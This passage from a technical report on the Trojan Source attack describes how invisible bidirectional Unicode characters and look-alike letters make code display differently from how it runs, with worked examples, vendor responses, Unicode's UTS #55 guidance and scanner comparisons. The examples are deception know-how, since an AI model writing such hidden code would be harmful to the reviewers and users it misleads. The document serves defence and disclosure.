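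Solidity had a partial ban before the disclosure, but version 0.8.16 still allowed the attack. Boucher and Anderson list no new defence for C# or JavaScript. Swift was not among the twelve languages they tested, and their list of patches does not mention it.

The table gives the version or date for each entry, since compilers can change from one release to the next.

| Response | Language and tool | What it covers | Version or date |
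|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects | Rust compiler | All nine characters in comments and strings, unless the programmer changes the setting | 1.56.1, November 2021 |
| Rejects | D compiler | Bidi control characters | October 2022 |
| Rejects some | Solidity compiler | Overrides and embeddings, but not isolates | 0.8.16 |
| Warns by default | GCC, for C and C++ | Unterminated controls | GCC 12 |
| Warns by default | GHC, for Haskell | All nine characters | GHC 9.12 |
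| Optional check | clang-tidy, for C and C++ | Unterminated controls, right-to-left names and look-alike names | Added after the disclosure |
| Ban proposed | Scala specification | All nine characters, except as escapes | Under review |
| Declined | Python | Left to editors, review tools and project rules | November 2021 |
| Declined | Java | Left to editors, with a request for a compiler warning unresolved | Request lists Java 18 and 19 |
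| On hold | Go | Proposed check in `go vet` | Discussion locked November 2021 |
| No defence listed by Boucher and Anderson | C#, JavaScript | None | 2023 |

Boucher and Anderson wrote in 2023 that none of the twelve languages they had tested had changed its specification. All twelve therefore remained formally vulnerable even where one compiler blocked the attack, because another compiler for the same language could still accept the file. C and C++ programmers already face a version of this problem, because GCC 12 warns about the `isAdmin` example by default, while LLVM's check for it runs only in clang-tidy.

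## What editors and code hosts did, from November 2021

Cox, the Python team and the Java team all wanted the programs that display code to deal with Trojan Source. In October 2021, shortly before the disclosure, Boucher and Anderson tested their examples in ten code editors and on the websites of three code hosts (GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket), using Windows 10, macOS Big Sur and Ubuntu Linux 20.04. Most of the editors and websites showed reviewers the false version of the code.

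### The test of October 2021

The table shows how the editors handled the reordering attack. "False program" means the reader saw the harmless code the attacker wanted them to see.

| Editor | Windows | macOS | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual Studio Code | False program | False program | False program |
| Atom | False program | False program | False program |
| Eclipse | Garbled text | False program | False program |
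| Emacs | False program | Underscores | False program |
| Visual Studio | Garbled text | False program | Not tested |
| Xcode | Not tested | False program | Not tested |
| vim | Garbled text | Code points visible | Code points visible |
| IntelliJ | Control characters visible | Control characters visible | Control characters visible |
| Notepad++ | Control characters visible | Not tested | Not tested |
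| Sublime Text | Text not reordered | Text not reordered | Text not reordered |

Six of the ten editors showed the false program on at least one system. Sublime Text ignored the control characters, and vim printed their code points instead of applying the bidirectional algorithm. Leaving out the algorithm stops the attack, but the Unicode Consortium warns that doing so makes Hebrew and Arabic illegible, because their letters then run from left to right.

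All three code hosts showed the false program in Chrome, Firefox and Edge, but in Safari the text appeared in the wrong order. The reader's browser arranges the characters that a code host sends, so reviewers using different browsers can see the same page differently.

The homoglyph attack worked in almost every combination that Boucher and Anderson tested, making two functions appear to have the same name. The exceptions were both on Windows, where Eclipse had no glyph for the Cyrillic letter and vim drew it incorrectly. These look like display faults, and neither editor gave a warning.

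### Four ways to show the problem

A tool that displays code can respond in several ways. The first line of the C attack shows how three of them differ:

```
Stored:              /*<RLO> } <LRI>if (isAdmin)<PDI> <LRI> begin admins only */
Under a banner:      /* begin admins only */ if (isAdmin) {
With visible codes:  /*[U+202E] } [U+2066]if (isAdmin)[U+2069] [U+2066] begin admins only */
Token by token:      /* begin admins only if (isAdmin) { */
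```

A banner is a warning shown above the file. It leaves the misleading line unchanged, so the reader has to work out what is wrong with that line.

Visible codes appear where the hidden characters are. In the example, they also cancel the reordering, as they do in GCC's warnings. *Avoiding Source Code Spoofing* (Davis, Leroy and colleagues, 2022), a proposal for a Unicode working group, favoured this treatment for the characters that open and close a stretch of text. The Unicode Consortium's later guidance recommends labelling the character but keeping its effect, because cancelling it can scramble text that was correct.

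The third method keeps the lexical tokens in their stored order and applies the bidirectional algorithm only within each token. The comment's `*/` then stays at the right-hand end, so the reader can see that the whole line is a comment.

An editor can also highlight only text whose order seems deliberately misleading. This interferes least with ordinary Hebrew and Arabic text, but it depends on how accurately the editor detects misleading order.

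### GitLab, GitHub and Bitbucket

GitLab acted first, announcing a fix on 28 October, four days before the embargo ended (George, 2021, *GitLab Security Release*). The fix covered the pages for viewing source files and merge requests (GitLab's name for proposed changes). GitLab rated the flaw 6.5 out of 10, lower than NVD's 8.3 for the general attack. In its score, GitLab counted harm to the code's integrity but none to confidentiality or availability.

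According to GitLab's *Class: Gitlab::Unicode*, the public code behind the warning searches for every character with the Unicode property Bidi Control. That property covers the nine bidi control characters and the directional marks, which Rust's check and GCC's default setting ignore. When a reader points at a highlighted character, a small message labels it "potentially unwanted". GitLab's *File: html_gitlab_spec.rb*, a test from the later version 17.6, checks that this highlight still appears on the JavaScript stretched-string attack.

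Boucher and Anderson write that GitLab also marks potential homoglyphs. The same code has a second pattern that matches characters a reader could mistake for an ordinary space, but it has no pattern for look-alike letters.

GitHub's warning came on 31 October. This was a change of position, since karalabe had reported in 2017 that GitHub did not care about such attacks. GitHub's *Warning about bidirectional Unicode text* (2021) describes a warning on any file that contains such text and advises readers to open the file in an editor that shows the hidden characters. Boucher and Anderson report that GitHub also displays the code points. The Eclipse Foundation, which supports open-source projects, pointed its developers to the new warning. The foundation knew of no real attack but thought the press coverage made one likely.

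Atlassian, the company behind Bitbucket, timed its announcement for midnight UTC on 1 November, when the embargo ended. Its *Multiple Products Security Advisory* (2021) lists seven affected product lines that customers run on their own servers, including every version of Bitbucket before 6.10.14. Those customers had to install an update. In its notice for cloud products, Atlassian said it had already fixed Bitbucket Cloud, Jira, Confluence and Trello.

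Bitbucket displays and highlights bidirectional control characters in place. These include overrides, isolates and the characters that close them, according to Atlassian's *FAQ for CVE-2021-42574*. Atlassian still described the warning in a support page updated in September 2025. According to that page, mobile apps highlight the characters but omit the message explaining why.

Smaller products responded in the same ways. For example, VisualSVN's *Unicode bidirectional control characters warning in the web interface* describes a banner in version 5.0 and later of its server software.

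### GitHub's second warning and the curl test

GitHub's first warning did not cover homoglyphs, as Altfield noted when publishing a separate check for GitHub projects. On 1 May 2025, GitHub added a warning for files with "hidden Unicode text" (GitHub, 2025). It did not list the characters in its announcement, but it said that hidden text can make code appear one way and be interpreted another, especially by AI, and linked to research on tag characters.

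Two weeks later the developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, reported that look-alike characters could still go undetected. In a test described in *detecting malicious unicode* (2025), James Fuller, a contributor to the project, submitted a large clean-up of some scripts in which he had replaced an ASCII letter in one web address with a look-alike. Neither the human reviewers nor the project's automatic checks detected the change.

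The post reproduces the problem with a Latin g and an Armenian letter that looks the same. GitHub's comparison page, which shows the old and new versions of a file side by side, marked the line as changed, but the two versions looked identical. A screenshot from Gitea, another code host, shows a warning on the replacement letter.

A reader pointed out that GitHub had just introduced its new warning. The reply was that the warning did not help here, since a look-alike letter is visible. Later that day, GitHub told curl that it had raised the matter internally as a security issue and was working on a fix. Meanwhile, curl had added its own check, which rejects non-ASCII text outside a short list of permitted characters and files.

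Boucher and Anderson had not tested whether the reviewers of a real project would miss their attacks. Fuller's test was a single trial and used a homoglyph in an address, which is easier to hide than a reordered line of code. Still, all of the reviewers missed the change, even though they were experienced and the disclosure was more than three years old.

### Visual Studio Code and other editors

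On the day of the disclosure, Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's free code editor, had no proper way to display bidi control characters. One suggested workaround was to open the file as CP 437, an encoding from before Unicode, which shows each byte as a separate character. A right-to-left override then appears as `ΓÇ«`. In *On “Trojan Source” Attacks*, Cox called this a kludge and hoped for a real warning soon.

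The next release provided one. Visual Studio Code's *October 2021 (version 1.62)* (2021) says that the editor now shows directional formatting characters by default, though a user can turn this off. The example is a payment with a right-to-left override and the character that closes it. If they enclose the three numbers, the line looks like this:

```
// from, to, amount
Stored:     transferBalance(<RLO>5678,6776,4321<PDF>,"USD");
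Displayed:  transferBalance(1234,6776,8765,"USD");
```

A reader would think account 1234 pays 8,765 dollars, but the stored line takes 4,321 dollars from account 5678. The recipient stays the same because 6776 reads the same in both directions. Most compilers would reject control characters in this position, so the example shows the display problem better than it shows a working attack.

A month later, VS Code went further than any of the code hosts had by highlighting uncommon invisible characters and characters that look like ASCII ones (Visual Studio Code, *November 2021 (version 1.63)*, 2021). The highlighting covers the `sayHello` attack and the zero-width space that splits the end of a comment.

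The new feature had stated limits. It uses a heuristic to detect look-alike characters, and whether two characters look alike depends partly on the font. By default, it skips Markdown, a documentation format. For code from an unknown source, the release notes recommend Restricted Mode, which VS Code uses for folders the user has not marked as trusted. In that mode, it highlights every non-ASCII character.

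VS Code's third change, in version 1.66 in March 2022, was to keep tokens in their stored order. Visual Studio, Microsoft's larger programming tool, already did this, which may explain its "garbled" result on Windows in the October test. An editor that keeps the end of a comment on the right would display neither the line as stored nor the false program.

Boucher and Anderson cite a November 2021 change to Emacs that highlights only suspected malicious uses of bidi control characters. JetBrains's IntelliJ had already displayed the characters on all three systems. Apple's Xcode had shown the false program, and the 2023 paper's account of the industry response includes no later fix.

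### Whether syntax colouring is enough

Cox had good reason to claim that coloured comments would reveal the attacks in the paper's examples. An editor chooses colours from the stored text, much as a compiler finds tokens, and each character keeps its colour when the bidirectional algorithm moves it. In the C attack, `if (isAdmin) {` should therefore appear in the colour of a comment. In the Python early-return attack, `return` should stand out from the docstring around it.

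Boucher and Anderson saw such odd colours only in some editors, though, and colour is no help at all when the attack swaps two tokens of the same kind. Davis and colleagues give an example in the language Ada, where `*` can repeat a string and `&` joins two strings:

```
Stored:     7 * "1"&"0"
Displayed:  7 * "0"&"1"
```

The program produces 11111110, but a reader would expect 00000001. Both strings have the same colour, so nothing looks wrong.

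The colours can even support the deception if the editor and the compiler disagree about where a line ends. Unicode has several characters for a line break, including U+2028, the line separator. The Unicode Consortium gives this example in C:

```
Stored:     // Check preconditions.<U+2028>if (arg == (void*)0) return -1;
Displayed:  // Check preconditions.
            if (arg == (void*)0) return -1;
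```

The second displayed line is a safety check that stops the function if `arg` points to nothing. C does not recognise U+2028 as a line break, so the compiler treats everything after `//` as a comment and the check never runs. An editor that breaks the line at U+2028 shows the check on its own line and colours it as working code.

The reverse can happen with U+0085, another line-break character. Ada ends a comment at this character, but some editors do not start a new line there. An instruction placed after it, such as `return null;`, then runs even though the editor colours it as a comment and shows it as the end of a sentence.

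Colours also work less well for people who cannot distinguish them. The Unicode Consortium advises editors to vary brightness as well as hue, or to use italics and bold.

### What a warning leaves undone

A warning does not stop anyone from accepting a change. GitHub told users in 2021 that they could ignore its warning if they had used bidirectional characters intentionally and correctly. Altfield's check for GitHub projects also only warns, because it comments on the pull request but does not fail. Altfield suggests making it fail after commenting, to make it clearer to reviewers that the code should not be merged.

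Each warning also appears only in the product that added it. Developers send patches by e-mail, compare versions in a terminal and read code in compiler messages. The Unicode Consortium points out that these tools show source code as plain text and cannot be expected to analyze its structure. A reviewer who approves a patch from an e-mail does not see GitHub's banner, and a VS Code user who has turned off the display of control characters loses that protection in every project.

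Other companies have had to explain how to remove the warnings. One is K15t, which makes an add-on that publishes pages from Confluence, Atlassian's software for shared documents. K15t says the add-on cannot tell legitimate uses of the characters from malicious ones, and gives customers code to hide the warnings either everywhere or only in certain parts of a page.

### The cost to people who write in other scripts

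Warnings about unusual characters are most useful in projects where nearly all the text is ASCII. An Armenian letter in a web address in curl is almost certainly a mistake or an attack, but Cyrillic letters are everywhere in a Russian program, and many of them look like Latin ones.

In January 2022 Davis and colleagues cited a Twitter post showing that the software had highlighted individual letters in ordinary Russian text because they resembled Latin letters. Davis and colleagues thought users would very likely find this unacceptable. Visual Studio Code's *January 2022 (version 1.64)* (2022) introduced settings to reduce such false alarms. By default, VS Code now allows characters common in the language of the editor or the operating system. This spares Russian programmers most of the highlighting, but a Cyrillic letter in an English name may also go unhighlighted on their computers.

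The Unicode Consortium advises against highlighting single letters just because they look like ASCII. People who write in other scripts would turn the warnings off, although they are the most likely to type a look-alike by accident after forgetting to switch keyboards. The Consortium recommends comparing whole names instead. This comparison would catch the two `sayHello` functions but miss Fuller's web address, which is not a name in the program and has no second version to compare it with.

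The characters that the tools warn about also make Hebrew and Arabic text readable. In an example from Davis and colleagues, the parts of a Hebrew comment containing "UAX9" and "HL4" appear on screen in the wrong order. A right-to-left embedding around the comment corrects this. If a project forbids that character, the programmer may have to reword or split the comment. The proposal links to a 2015 Stack Overflow question about how to write right-to-left comments in Visual Studio.

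Replacing invisible direction marks with visible symbols can also undo the corrections they make. In another example, a programmer makes a line of Rust with Hebrew names readable by adding a left-to-right mark after each name and a right-to-left mark at the end of the comment. When a code such as `[U+200E]` replaces each mark, the line is hard to read and the comment is in the wrong order again. The Rust playground, a website for trying out Rust code, shows a dot for each mark. The dots have no direction of their own, so the line returns to its original scrambled order.

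The Unicode Consortium recommends showing directional marks as small arrows that take up no space and don't change the order of the text. Windows Notepad displays them this way.

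## Unicode's guidance and the reordering that most fixes miss, 2022 to 2026

Most of the checks that followed the 2021 disclosure look for bidi control characters, but the Unicode Consortium treats those characters as only one cause of the problem. Any Hebrew or Arabic in a program can also make the code around it appear in a misleading order. Because software cannot display those languages properly without the bidirectional algorithm, the Consortium did not change the algorithm and instead asked developers to change how their tools display code.

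### From proposal to standard

Davis and colleagues set out this position in January 2022, when they proposed a working group on source code. They noted that Unicode had contained and documented characters that reorder text since its first version in 1991, but accepted that the Consortium's advice had not reached the people who needed it. The advice was spread over four specifications, and only a few tools had followed it, including the Rust compiler, Visual Studio and an add-on for OCaml. Compiler developers rarely need deep knowledge of Unicode, so few were likely to find the advice and work out how it applied to code.

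The proposal took neither side in the dispute between Cox and the Trojan Source researchers. It recommended fixes in compilers, editors and general lint tools, because people build the same code with different compilers and read it in different editors.

The Consortium set up the group with Mark Davis, one of its founders, as chair. According to Davis's *Source Code Handling* (2023), the first results were changes to two annexes of the Unicode Standard in September 2022. UAX #9, which specifies the bidirectional algorithm, gained an example about program text. Here TV stands for a variable name made of two Hebrew letters:

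```
Stored:     x + TV == 1
Displayed:  x + 1 == VT
```

The program adds the Hebrew variable to `x` and checks whether the sum is 1. A reader sees `x + 1` compared with the variable, because the bidirectional algorithm also displays the `==` and the digit that follow the Hebrew letters from right to left. The annex recommends an existing rule, HL4, which lets software split a line into segments and apply the algorithm to each separately.

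The other annex, UAX #31, covers names and syntax. The group clarified that the annex's white space rule applies to programming languages. Under that rule, programmers can put directional marks between lexical tokens to correct the display.

*Proposed changes to Unicode properties and reports for source code handling* (Leroy and Davis, 2022), submitted that October, contained the first text of a separate standard. Honermann (2022) then asked the C++ committee's Unicode study group for corrections in *Seeking comments on a newly proposed Unicode TS*. The Unicode Consortium took public comments on *Proposed Draft UTS #55, Unicode Source Code Handling* until 3 January 2023, and on *Draft UTS #55, Unicode Source Code Handling* until 4 July.

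The Unicode Consortium announced the finished standard, UTS #55, in September 2023 and retired the working group. Software can conform to Unicode without following UTS #55. Version 2, dated 29 January 2024, made one correction, to how languages that ignore capitalisation should compare names, according to the Consortium's *Proposed Update UTS #55, Unicode Source Code Handling*. Version 2 was still current in August 2026.

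### Deceptions without control characters

UTS #55 and the 2022 proposal both contain working deceptions that use none of the nine bidi control characters. One is a C++ statement that prints "encountered", then one of two strings, then "errors". This part chooses the string:

```
Stored:     (errors == 0 ? "<RLM>" : " 0 <RLM>")
Displayed:  (errors == 0 ? " 0 " : "")
```

C++ uses the first string if the condition is true and the second if it is false. A reader expects "encountered 0 errors" when nothing has gone wrong, but the program prints it only when there are errors. Each string contains a right-to-left mark, which acts like a Hebrew letter, so everything between the two marks appears in reverse order.

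An example in the language Ada has no invisible characters at all. In it, A stands for alef, the first letter of the Hebrew alphabet, and T for tav, the last:

```
Stored:     for Hebrew_Letter in Wide_Character range 'T' .. 'A' loop
Displayed:  for Hebrew_Letter in Wide_Character range 'A' .. 'T' loop
```

The loop appears to go through the whole alphabet. In the file, the range starts at tav and ends at alef, which has a lower code point. Ada treats such a range as empty, so the loop never runs.

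The next example is in Rust. It has square brackets around the names of the hidden marks, because the operator itself consists of angle brackets:

```
Stored:     return x [RLM]<<[RLM][LRM] 8;
Displayed:  return x >> 8;
```

The operator `<<` shifts the bits of a number to the left, and `>>` shifts them to the right. The software mirrors the brackets when they are between two right-to-left marks, so `<<` looks like `>>`. A reader thinks the program divides `x` by 256, but it multiplies `x` by 256 (unless the result is too large to store).

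Davis and colleagues also give a C++ line that prints a password. A and B stand for Hebrew letters:

```
Stored:     printf(R"(A(B)"?password:")");
Displayed:  printf(R"((B)A"?password:")");
```

A raw string in C++ starts with `R"(` and ends at the next `)"`. On screen, that ending appears near the end of the line, so `password` looks like part of a harmless string. In the file, the ending comes directly after the B, and the code that follows chooses between the variable `password` and the string `")"`. C++ treats the raw string as true, so it selects `password`.

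Two one-letter comments are enough to swap operators. A reviewer at LLVM pointed this out during work on clang-tidy's check for right-to-left names, with an example in which A and G are Hebrew letters:

```
Stored:     a /*A*/ * - /*G*/ b
Displayed:  a /*G*/ - * /*A*/ b
```

The compiler multiplies `a` by minus `b`, but the displayed code subtracts the value `b` points to from `a`. The check missed this because it examined only names, and the reviewer recommended extending it to strings and comments.

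Line breaks can also hide code, as in the C example where a line separator (U+2028) makes a safety check part of a comment. Davis lists this as a separate category of deception, alongside look-alikes and reordering.

GCC's default check and Rust's two bidi lints miss all of these, for different reasons:

| Cause of the deception | GCC's default check | Rust's bidi lints |
|---|---|---|
| Directional marks in a string | Misses them, because a mark opens nothing that could remain open. The stricter `any` setting reports them | Miss them, because marks are not among the nine characters |
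| Hebrew letters in a range, raw string or comment | Misses them, because they are ordinary letters. The check also does not cover Ada | Miss them for the same reason |
| Directional marks around an operator | Does not arise, because C++ does not allow marks between tokens | Miss them, because the lints cover only strings and comments, and marks are not on the list |
| Line separator in a comment | Misses it. The character starts with the byte E2, so GCC examines it, but it is not a bidi control character | Miss it. Rust ends a line only at an ordinary line feed, so the same trick works there |

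In a project written entirely in English, directional marks and line separators would be more useful to an attacker than Hebrew letters, which would stand out. Davis and colleagues included examples with marks for this reason. GitLab's highlighting covers directional marks, so it would draw attention to both the C++ string and the Rust shift.

### Look-alike names and mixed scripts

Reordering plays no part in the C function that should fill a table with zeros but clears only the diagonal. Its outer loop contains these lines, with the Cyrillic letter written as its code point:

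```
double* row = matrix[i];
for (int <U+0456> = 0; <U+0456> < columns; ++<U+0456>) {
  row[i] = 0.0;
}
```

Because `row[i]` uses the Latin letter, the function sets one cell in each row of a three-by-three table to zero three times and leaves the other six cells unchanged. If there are more rows than columns, it also writes past the end of some rows.

One possible defence is mixed-script detection, which warns about names that contain letters from more than one script. It would produce many false alarms if applied to whole names. A Russian web server might well use the name `HTTPЗапрос`, where `Запрос` is Russian for "request". UTS #55 therefore splits each name into chunks before checking it. A new chunk starts at any capital directly after or before a lower-case letter, and underscores also separate chunks. `HTTPЗапрос` becomes `HTTP` and `Запрос`, each in a single script.

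A chunk that mixes scripts causes a warning only if a reader could mistake it for a chunk in one script. `Строкa` looks entirely Russian but ends in a Latin a, so it causes a warning. `Δt`, a common name for a change in time, causes none because readers can easily see that it combines Greek and Latin letters.

Mixed-script detection does not catch the Cyrillic letter in the table function, because a one-letter name cannot mix scripts. It also misses a function named `ехр`, written entirely in Cyrillic letters, which looks like the standard function `exp`. Catching these requires comparing names with each other. The Unicode Consortium specifies an operation that reduces each name to a "skeleton", and two different names with the same skeleton are confusable.

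A tool can compare names within one file, across a set of files, or only where the language's rules make both names visible at the same point. The last option gives the fewest false alarms but is the hardest to build. Malcolm had faced this choice with the GCC prototype. The Consortium argues that the extra warnings from a broader comparison would probably still point to mistakes or attacks. Rust compares all the names in a package, so it would warn about a Rust version of the table function.

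Rust's comparison can miss names that look identical when they contain right-to-left letters, because it compares the shapes of the characters but not their order on the screen. If A again stands for alef, the stored names `xA1` and `x1A` both appear as `x1A`, because the digit after the Hebrew letter moves to its left. To catch such pairs, the Consortium added a function called bidiSkeleton to ICU, its software library, in October 2023.

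Look-alikes can also disguise the end of a comment, as in this line of Java:

```
/* Check preconditions... ∗/ message.requireNonNull(); /* OK. */
```

The first `∗/` contains a mathematical operator (U+2217) in place of an asterisk, so the comment continues to the end of the line and the check that `message` exists never runs. UTS #55 recommends a warning when a comment contains text that looks like the comment's end. It does not recommend this for strings, because curly quotation marks are common in them and would cause too many false alarms.

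### Ordering code by token

For reordering, the standard's main remedy is to display code according to its structure. An editor that follows UTS #55 works in three steps:

1. It splits each line into small units called atoms. Most tokens are one atom, and so is each run of spaces between them. In a string or comment, the opening and closing symbols are separate atoms from the contents.
2. It arranges the atoms in a single direction, usually left to right, throughout the file.
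3. It applies the bidirectional algorithm inside each atom. Numbers always run left to right, and the text of a comment takes its direction from its first strong character.

The line `if x + TV == 1 {`, for example, has 13 atoms: seven tokens and six spaces. The two Hebrew letters still run from right to left, but the name stays between the plus sign and the `==`, so the reader sees `if x + VT == 1 {`.

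The result is the same as if each atom were in its own isolate. An unterminated override in a comment can rearrange the comment's contents, but it cannot move the `*/` or any code after it. This defeats the 2021 reordering attacks. It also corrects the C++ string, the Ada range and the Rust shift, because a mark or letter in one atom no longer affects its neighbours.

The extra work may be small for a web-based editor. UTS #55 suggests putting each atom in its own HTML element and setting that element's direction. Editors with syntax highlighting usually have most of these elements already.

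Strings can contain code, such as search patterns or structured data, that needs further analysis. In one of the Consortium's examples, an Arabic entry in a string of structured data makes a value look like the label of the next entry. An editor that treats the whole string as one atom would still display it that way.

The line-separator trick needs a different fix, because the editor and the compiler end the line in different places. The Unicode Consortium wants programming languages either to recognise all of Unicode's line breaks or to reject any they don't, even in comments. Editors should start a new line at every such break. If the language treats the new line as part of the comment, the editor should too, so that the hidden safety check appears in the comment colour.

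### Conversion to plain text

Terminals, e-mails and compiler messages do not order code by token. For these, UTS #55 defines a "conversion to plain text", which changes the stored file so that it displays correctly under the ordinary bidirectional algorithm. The program's meaning must stay the same, so the procedure suits only languages that allow directional marks between tokens. For each line, a conversion tool does the following:

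1. It removes all left-to-right and right-to-left marks from the spaces between tokens.
2. After each atom that could leave the following text running right to left, it inserts a left-to-right mark (LRM) at the first position where this does not change the program. For a string, that position is after the closing quotation mark.
3. If the text of a comment could start from right to left, it inserts a first strong isolate (FSI) at the beginning. It also closes any controls that would otherwise affect code after the comment.
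4. It reports an error if it cannot correct the line.

This is the Ada range before and after conversion:

```
Before, stored:     range 'T' .. 'A' loop
Before, displayed:  range 'A' .. 'T' loop
After, stored:      range 'T'<LRM> .. 'A'<LRM> loop
After, displayed:   range 'T' .. 'A' loop
```

The first mark separates the two Hebrew letters, so the algorithm no longer reverses the text between them. A reviewer now sees that the range runs backwards, even in a plain terminal.

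The Rust shift needs only the first step. Its three marks lie between tokens, so the tool removes them, and the line then displays as `return x << 8;`. The marks in the C++ example are inside strings, where removing them would change the program. C++ also doesn't allow a correcting mark between the two strings. The procedure would stop with an error at the digit 0 in that line, which would at least alert the reviewer.

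The procedure sometimes inserts more marks than a line needs so that later edits do not disturb the order. Running it again changes nothing, so a project can require it for every contribution, as many do with automatic formatting. Reviewers then see the correct order whatever software they use.

The Rust shift works only because Rust permits marks between tokens. If a language adopts this part of Unicode's advice without a conversion tool, honest programmers can correct their code, but attackers also gain a new way to disguise theirs.

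### Why the Consortium opposes a ban

UTS #55 advises against prohibiting directional formatting characters. It suggests, at most, a warning when a control character's effect extends from one atom into another. GCC's default check is close to this. Rust's lints and D's ban are stricter because they also reject controls that the programmer has closed properly.

A ban would not stop the Ada range, which contains only letters. It would also take away a tool from people whose code is already hard to read. In this C# example from the Unicode Consortium, capitals stand for Hebrew letters:

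```
Stored:     Console.WriteLine("ERROR: {0} {1}", MESSAGE, this);
Displayed:  Console.WriteLine("EGASSEM ,"{1} {0} :RORRE, this);
```

The programmer has translated a message and a variable name with no intent to deceive, but the display splits the string in two and puts the variable where the message should start.

Control characters can also affect what a sentence seems to mean. In an Arabic string that reads "YouTube is a subsidiary of Google", with both company names in Latin letters, a right-to-left embedding keeps the names in the correct order. If the programmer replaces the embedding with a visible escape, as Rust's error message suggests, the running program still displays the sentence correctly, but in the source code it appears to read "Google is a subsidiary of YouTube". The escape is safer for a reviewer who reads only the code around the string, but misleading for one who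 has to check the Arabic.

Wider bans on invisible characters would affect spelling. The Persian word for "update" contains a zero-width non-joiner (U+200C), which keeps two letters from connecting. Without it, the word becomes the name Behrooz. UTS #55 allows this character in identifiers and recommends a warning only where the character has no effect.

The conversion procedure conflicts with both compilers' defences. When a Hebrew comment runs to the end of a line, the procedure puts an FSI at the start of the comment and leaves it open, because the line break closes it. GCC's default check treats the FSI as unterminated and warns about it. Rust's lint rejects an FSI in any comment, so a Rust programmer who converts a file with Hebrew comments would have to turn the lint off. Davis and colleagues had suggested that lint tools could allow control characters in comments that run to the end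 of a line, where they cannot move any code. Making this exception in GCC and Rust would remove most of the conflict at little risk.

### Who has adopted the guidance

The table covers the main recommendations and the examples of adoption in UTS #55:

| Recommendation | Adopted by | Remaining difference |
|---|---|---|
| Order code by token | Visual Studio, and VS Code since version 1.66 | Comments always run left to right |
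| Show invisible characters without disturbing the text | Windows Notepad for directional marks and joiners, VS Code for variation selectors (characters that choose between forms of a symbol) | Each covers only some characters |
| Allow directional marks between tokens | Ada 2012 and Rust | Rust treats the marks as spaces |
| Recognise all of Unicode's line breaks | Ada 2012 | Rust recognises only the line feed |
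| Warn about confusable names | Rust | Misses names that differ only in stored order |
| Warn about unusual characters in names | Rust | None listed |
| Convert code to plain text | None listed | No published test cases |

Much of this was in place before UTS #55 existed. Ada's rules date from 2012, and the January 2022 proposal already cited Visual Studio's token order and Rust's warnings about names as examples. VS Code made its change in March 2022, a year and a half before the standard was published. The table is therefore better evidence that the recommendations are practical than that anyone adopted them because of UTS #55.

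The examples include no code host, although most review of open-source code takes place on such sites, and no tool for converting code to plain text. The Unicode Consortium (2026) still had two related tasks open on 20 November 2026. One is to correct a shortcut in the bidiSkeleton specification that overlooks four types of character, including right-to-left overrides. The other, which dates from 2023, is to write a proposal for publishing test cases for the plain-text conversion. Developers could use these to check that their tools insert and remove the right marks.

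## Repository scanners and the attacks found since disclosure

A project can run a scanner, a program that searches a repository's text files for suspicious characters, without waiting for its compiler, editor or code host to act on Trojan Source. A scanner can cover code in languages whose compilers accept bidi control characters. It can also cover build files such as `Makefile` and `package.json`, which Cox gave as a reason not to rely on compilers.

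JavaScript is one of those languages. CERT/CC published a statement from the developers of Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a web browser. They said the language specification requires them to allow these characters, and they recommended a scanning script from Red Hat.

Boucher and Anderson suggest scanning in the build pipeline, the automatic process that turns source code into a finished product, so that a match stops the build. Dark Reading's *3 ways to deal with the trojan source attack* also mentions scanning each change before it enters the repository, and quotes a researcher who favours tools that report the characters or strip them out.

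Reporting bidirectional control characters is safer than stripping them. If a tool strips them from the C attack, the screen shows the code in its true order, but the `if` is still inside the comment and the program still treats everyone as an administrator. Stripping them after the review also removes the evidence.

### Strict and lenient rules

A strict scanner reports any of the nine bidi control characters. A lenient one reports only unterminated controls in comments and strings.

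The strict rule is a simple search, so it works in any text file. Its false alarms come from legitimate uses, such as an embedding that puts the parts of a Hebrew comment in the right order. The security company Rapid7 (2021) recommends banning the characters in code bases written only in English or only in Arabic. This is sound advice for English but less convincing for Arabic, because most programming languages use English keywords, so even an all-Arabic team produces files that mix left-to-right and right-to-left text.

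The lenient rule allows correct uses, but the scanner has to know where comments and strings end, which differs between languages. It also misses controls that are closed but still mislead:

```
Stored:     pay("account <RLO>4321<PDF>");
Displayed:  pay("account 1234");
```

The program pays account 4321, but the PDF closes the override inside the string, so only the strict rule reports this line.

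The lenient rule also raises false alarms, for example on unclosed control characters that some programming tools insert and on harmless ones in comments that run to the end of the line.

### Red Hat's script and the researchers' search pattern

Red Hat's *find-unicode-control* (2021) is a short Python script that applies the strict rule. It lists the characters it finds in each file and exits with an error code that a build pipeline can use to stop the build. A slower mode adds line numbers. A companion script checks every branch and tagged version of a repository.

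By default, the Python script searches for every character that Unicode classes as a format character. These include the nine controls, the directional marks, the zero-width space and the tag characters (a block of invisible characters that mirror ASCII). They also include characters with everyday uses, such as the non-joiner in Persian spelling and the byte order mark that some Windows programs put at the start of a file. The option `-p bidi` limits the search to the nine controls.

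According to its instructions, the script was "quickly hacked together" for mostly left-to-right code and will raise false alarms on right-to-left text. But Hebrew or Arabic letters alone do not trigger it, because it reports only the invisible characters that may accompany them.

The script's more serious weakness is the list of files it skips. It ignores HTML, translation files and anything ending in `.txt`, presumably because such files often contain legitimate format characters. This excludes `CMakeLists.txt`, which holds the build instructions for many C and C++ programs. The script also reads only files that the system identifies as text, so it skips `package.json` on the many systems that classify it as application data. Users can add exclusions in a settings file, but they have to edit the script to remove the built-in ones.

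For older systems, Red Hat gives a one-line search command, which it describes as less powerful than the script. However, the command searches for more characters than the `-p bidi` mode, covering three directional marks as well as the nine controls. It would find the C++ string that uses right-to-left marks to reverse an error message. Red Hat also scanned its own products and, by February 2022, had found no malicious characters of this kind.

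Boucher and Anderson's published search pattern applies the lenient rule. It looks for a quotation mark or comment symbol, then an unclosed control, then the end of the string or comment. It is less exact than GCC's check in three ways:

- It checks isolates separately from embeddings and overrides. It therefore accepts the sequence RLE LRI PDF PDI, in which GCC correctly finds an open embedding.
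- It accepts a control that is closed on a later line of the same comment, although the control has already disturbed its own line.
- It recognises only comments that start with `/*`, `//` or `#`, so it misses SQL comments that start with `--`.

These limits matter less when a search is used to survey a billion commits than when it is a project's only defence. The table shows what each search finds in a file it reads.

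| Hidden or misleading text | Script, default | Script, `-p bidi` | One-line search | Researchers' pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclosed override in a C comment | Found | Found | Found | Found |
| Closed override in a string | Found | Found | Found | Missed |
| Right-to-left mark in a string | Found | Missed | Found | Missed |
| Zero-width space inside `*/` | Found | Missed | Missed | Missed |
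| Invisible variation selectors in a string | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
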